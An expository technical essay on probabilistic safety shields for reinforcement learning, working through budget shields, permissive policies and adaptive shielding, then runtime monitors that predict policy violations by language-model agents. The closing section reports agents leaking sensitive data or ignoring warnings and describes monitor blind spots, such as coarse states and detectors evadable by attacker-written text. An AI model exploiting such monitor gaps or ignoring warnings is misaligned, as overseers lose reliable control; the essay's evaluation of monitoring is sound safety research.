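Many of these shields check each action separately and permit it if the risk from that point on, assuming the safest choices afterwards, is within a limit. The total risk can still exceed the limit, as in this example adapted from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026). A robot ends every trip with a manoeuvre that fails with probability 0.1. At two earlier points it can take a shortcut, which also fails with probability 0.1. The risk of failure during the trip is 19% with one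 shortcut and 27.1% with both. A limit of 20% per action permits both, because the risk calculated at each shortcut is only 19%. The calculation at the first assumes that the robot will skip the second, and by the second the robot has already completed the first without failing.

A shield that relies on point estimates can also permit actions that exceed its risk limit. Suppose a robot has ten possible shortcuts, each of which causes a crash with probability 0.1. The engineers test each one 20 times, and their shield permits those that crashed in at most 5% of the tests. Each shortcut has a 39% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 99%. An agent rewarded for speed then learns to use a shortcut that passed, even though its crash risk is twice the permitted level. Confidence limits prevent this. If the engineers divide an error probability of 5% among the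 ten shortcuts, even 20 tests without a crash give an upper limit of 23% on a shortcut's crash probability, so the shield blocks all ten.

### A budget for risk

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve both problems with a robust MDP and a running budget:

1. Use recorded transitions to build Clopper–Pearson intervals that contain the true probabilities with the required confidence.
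2. For every state $s$, compute an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the unsafe probability under the safest policy and the worst allowed transition probabilities. For a temporal-logic safety requirement, do this on the product with an automaton.
3. Start each run with a budget $y$ equal to the permitted risk $p$. This requires $\beta(s_0)\le p$ in the initial state $s_0$.
4. At each step, the agent proposes an action $a$ and a budget $v(s')\ge\beta(s')$ for every possible next state. The shield permits the proposal if

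$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\;\le\;y .$$

5. After the transition to $s'$, the new budget is $v(s')$.

If the agent chooses at random among several proposals, only the average of their left sides has to stay within $y$.

The delivery robot shows how the budget changes. Under the Clopper–Pearson intervals, the worst distribution has a crash probability of 0.0055 and a continuation probability of 0.918 in the slow gear, and 0.0216 and 0.82 in the normal gear. For a robot under way, the worst-case crash risk is therefore $\beta=0.067$ if it always uses the slow gear and 0.12 if it always uses the normal gear. Always using the slow gear meets the requirement of at most 0.08, but the agent earns more reward for faster trips.

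A crash always has budget 1, and a finished trip needs none. If the agent proposes the normal gear at the start, the budget $v$ for continuing must satisfy

$$0.0216\times1+0.82\,v\le0.08,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\le0.0712 .$$

This is above 0.067, so the shield permits the normal gear. A robot still under way after this step has a budget of 0.0712. A second step in the normal gear would need a budget of at least $0.0216+0.82\times0.067=0.0766$, so the agent must use the slow gear or pick the normal gear with a probability of at most 43%. A step in the slow gear raises the budget slightly, to 0.0716, because trips that finish safely use none of the budget, which leaves more for those still under way. After ten such steps, the budget is large enough for another step in the normal gear.

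### Why the budget works

The worst-case average of the budget never increases, and the budget equals 1 in every unsafe state, so the probability of entering an unsafe state is at most the initial budget $p$. The agent always has a permitted choice because it can take the safest action and propose $\beta(s')$ as the next budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove from this that every policy that obeys the shield is safe for every transition function in the uncertainty set. Such a policy is also safe in the real system if the set contains the true transition function, which holds at the set's confidence level.

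They also prove a converse. If a policy has a worst-case risk of at most $p$, the agent can follow it by proposing the policy's own remaining risk as the budget. With an exact $\beta$, the shield therefore costs no reward compared with the best policy that is safe for the whole set. If $\beta$ is too high by at most $e$, and $\beta(s_0)$ is below $p$, the loss in total reward is at most

$$2B\,\frac{e}{e+p-\beta(s_0)} ,$$

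where $B$ is a bound on the size of the total reward. For the robot, an error of 0.001 in $\beta$ could cost up to 14% of $B$, because $p$ is only slightly above $\beta(s_0)$. A shield that works on simplified states is just as safe, but this bound then requires the history of simplified states to determine the full history.

The converse seems to conflict with a theorem by Heck and colleagues. They prove that, in general, no shield can both enforce a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a run enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a safe button and a crash button. With a limit of 50%, a policy may press the crash button in one room but not in both. When a run enters the first room and the agent picks the crash button, an ordinary shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second.

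The budget shield avoids the conflict by requiring more information from the agent. Before the room is chosen at random, the agent must assign a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other.

### Tests against point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues handle unobserved transitions by assuming either that the graph is known or that every possible transition has a probability of at least some known $p_{\min}$. They tested both versions on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair, and the overall confidence was 95%.

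At small and moderate sample sizes, shields built from point estimates often failed to meet the required safety probability, although their agents frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement in the tests. Their agents earned less with little data, but as the data grew, their rewards approached those earned with a shield that used the true probabilities. In one Pacman variant, the smallest datasets produced no robust shield because $\beta(s_0)$ exceeded $p$.

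The simulations are a weak test of whether the agent stays within strict risk limits. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would show only that the risk is below about 6.4% at 95% confidence, so the assurance for stricter limits comes from the theorem.

### Permitting a fixed set of actions

A permissive policy is simpler to use because it lists the permitted actions for each state and has no budget to track. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) uses a mixed-integer linear program to find the largest list for which the requirement holds, whichever listed actions the agent takes and whatever the transition probabilities are within their allowed intervals. In the program, a yes-or-no variable for each action records whether it is on the list.

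In their example, a robot can reach its goal with one fast move or two medium ones, and every probability has a margin of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a required success probability of 0.65, the list contains only the fast move. Reducing the margin to 0.05 or the requirement to 0.6 allows both fast and medium moves.

On four benchmark families, the lists kept between 67% and 99.98% of the available actions in states with a choice, compared with 24% to 50% for a single policy. Running time depended more on the model's structure than on its size. A warehouse model with 11,012 states took 0.7 seconds with the faster of two formulations, while a vehicle model with 567 states took 2,565 seconds.

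These lists are more cautious than the budget shield because they have no budget. For the delivery robot with a limit of 8%, the list can contain only the slow gear, because an agent free to use the normal gear at every step could reach a worst-case risk of 12%. The budget shield permits the normal gear for some steps.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* applies a shield when the agent has only a log of an earlier policy's behavior. The method builds an interval MDP from the log and removes every action whose worst-case risk exceeds a threshold. It moves the earlier policy's probability for each removed action to the remaining ones. The new policy keeps these adjusted probabilities for actions with few samples in the log. For the other actions, the method optimizes reward using point estimates.

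The researchers repeated each test 1,000 times on four benchmarks, the largest with about 118,000 states. The shield improved average reward most when data were scarce. In Pacman, the average reward of the ten worst runs with a shield was higher than the average of all runs without one, at every dataset size. But the researchers judged safety from rewards, and a positive average reward doesn't show that the probability of unsafe behavior is within a limit.

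The confidence statement is also narrower than the one for the budget shield. The threshold applies to each action separately, without counting past risk, so a policy could take both shortcuts in the earlier example. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the program permits the actions that come closest, and the guarantee no longer covers that state.

### Updating the shield during learning

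Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with only the graph and rebuild a shield of this type as the agent collects data. They compare three ways of estimating the probabilities:

| Estimator | Result | Guarantee from finite data |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum a posteriori | One probability per transition | None |
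| Hoeffding's inequality | Intervals | Stated confidence |
| Linearly updating intervals | Intervals that can widen when data conflict | None |

The guarantee in the second row needs two corrections here. First, the printed formula for the margin lacks a square root, which would shrink the delivery robot's margin from 0.049 to 0.0024. This may be only a misprint, since the earlier offline method has the correct formula. Second, the newer method uses the full error probability at every update, the same mistake that Kueffner and colleagues found in statistical model checking.

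Training would not be safe even with correct intervals, because on 5% of steps the agent picks a random action from all those available, including ones the shield blocks. Brorholt and colleagues included these steps because a cautious shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from an untested one. When they restricted random steps to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions, and in two of five environments it missed better routes.

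The main experiments used the third estimator, with a risk threshold of 5% over the next 100 steps. In an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 3.9% of episodes with the shield and 99.2% without it. In an aircraft model, the figures were 8.3% with the shield and 7.3% without it, so the shield did not help. The agent had settled on an imperfect route early, and the shield kept it on that route because there was less data on the alternatives, which made them look worse.

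A shield that looks too few steps ahead can also miss a risk. In another environment, the agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the final policy took the dangerous road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. When the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead, the policy was never unsafe.

The timing of updates matters even when all the probabilities are known. In the example with two rooms, suppose a program updates the shield during a run to permit the dangerous button in whichever room the agent has entered. Each updated shield meets the 50% limit by itself, but an agent that always picks the dangerous button crashes on every run. Heck and colleagues therefore update their shields only between runs.

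### Where the first data come from

Before collecting data, engineers can guarantee only what follows from the graph or from other knowledge of the system. If the delivery robot can wait safely in its bay, a classical shield can keep it there. If every action might cause a crash and there is no known limit on the probabilities, no shield can guarantee a crash risk below 100%.

The initial data can come from a simulator, as in the tests by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, but the guarantee then depends on the simulator having the same transition probabilities as the real system. Logs from an existing controller avoid that problem, but they contain little about actions the controller rarely took.

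A budget shield can also collect new data at a controlled risk. Suppose the robot gets a third gear that nobody has tested, so its worst-case crash probability is 1. With a limit of 8% per trip, the agent may try this gear on the first step with a probability of 1.4%, provided it otherwise uses the slow gear, because

$$0.014\times1+0.986\times0.067\approx0.08 .$$

To show with 95% confidence that the new gear crashes on at most 1% of steps, the engineers need 299 tries without a crash, which would take about 22,000 trips at this rate. If the gear is very dangerous, they will probably find out much sooner. With a crash probability of 20%, the first crash comes after five tries on average, and they can then stop using the gear. Rejecting a bad action this way takes one crash, but a model with thousands of untested actions could lead to thousands of crashes.

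The limit also applies to each trip separately, so a risk of 8% per trip allows an average of 800 crashes in 10,000 training trips. If even one crash is unacceptable, the first data must come from a source other than the agent's own trials.

### Predicting violations by language-model agents

Researchers have also learned Markov chains from the behavior of language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as file search and email. An agent's full state includes its entire conversation, so the researchers first reduce it to a few features. Monitoring systems then use the learned chain to predict violations during a run and intervene when the predicted risk is too high.

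In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) describe each state by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They count transitions between these states in recorded runs and use PRISM to calculate the probability that a run will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. They tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

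| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn below 90% predicted safety | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop below 50% predicted safety | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 90% predicted safety | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The monitor clearly reduced unsafe behavior, but its threshold does not bound the risk. Even when it warned the agent at every predicted risk above 10%, 14.1% of runs were unsafe. The agent can ignore a warning, and the chain models an agent that receives no warnings.

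*ProbGuard* includes a PAC guarantee for the predicted probability, but the tested monitors don't meet its conditions. Wang and Wei calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs for an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence, but they used 30 per task. Even if none of those 30 runs had a violation, the violation probability per run could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. The monitor uses a single estimate of each transition probability, whereas the interval models of Skurka and colleagues also represent uncertainty about the probabilities.

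More runs would not fix a poor choice of states. In the example, one rule forbids leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on, but the model records only whether ten minutes have passed. An agent that has been away for one minute is therefore in the same state as one that has been away for nine, although the second is much closer to a violation. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such errors.

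*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the sensitivity of the data an agent has accessed, how powerful its tools are, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into five risk levels, the highest of which is a violation. The researchers recorded 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated tasks and fitted a separate chain for each of four task categories. On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step with the three most recent actions as context detected 57.9% of violations and raised false alarms on 47.1% of safe runs.

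Most of this success may come from knowing the task category. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with six of the other 157. A rule that flags every communication and data-handling task before it starts would detect 96.8% of the violations in the full dataset and wrongly flag 11.7% of the safe runs. The violation labels are also uncertain, because the labeling rules don't check whether an agent removed the sensitive data before sending an email.

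A statistical test rejected the assumption that the five levels form a Markov chain, and including the two previous levels raised the accuracy of next-level predictions from 75.3% to 83.6%. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simpler model because adding one previous level did not improve the detection of violations. This is reasonable for an alarm, but it means the calculated probabilities are not guaranteed bounds, however many runs they use.

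Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every agent would eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This result depends on the chain having no state for a completed task. Leaving out the delivery robot's finished state would also raise its eventual risk, from 5% to 100%. They note that real agents finish and stop, and they base the monitor on the risk over a limited number of steps.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) express security policies as logical rules and compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds however the uncertain facts in the rules are correlated. For example, two detectors that each miss 1% of private data may miss the same items, so the valid upper bound on the probability that both miss an item is 1%. On benchmarks for agents that use terminals and other tools,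 the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones. The bound still depends on the detectors' error rates, and a rate measured on ordinary documents may be far too low for text that an attacker has written to evade detection.
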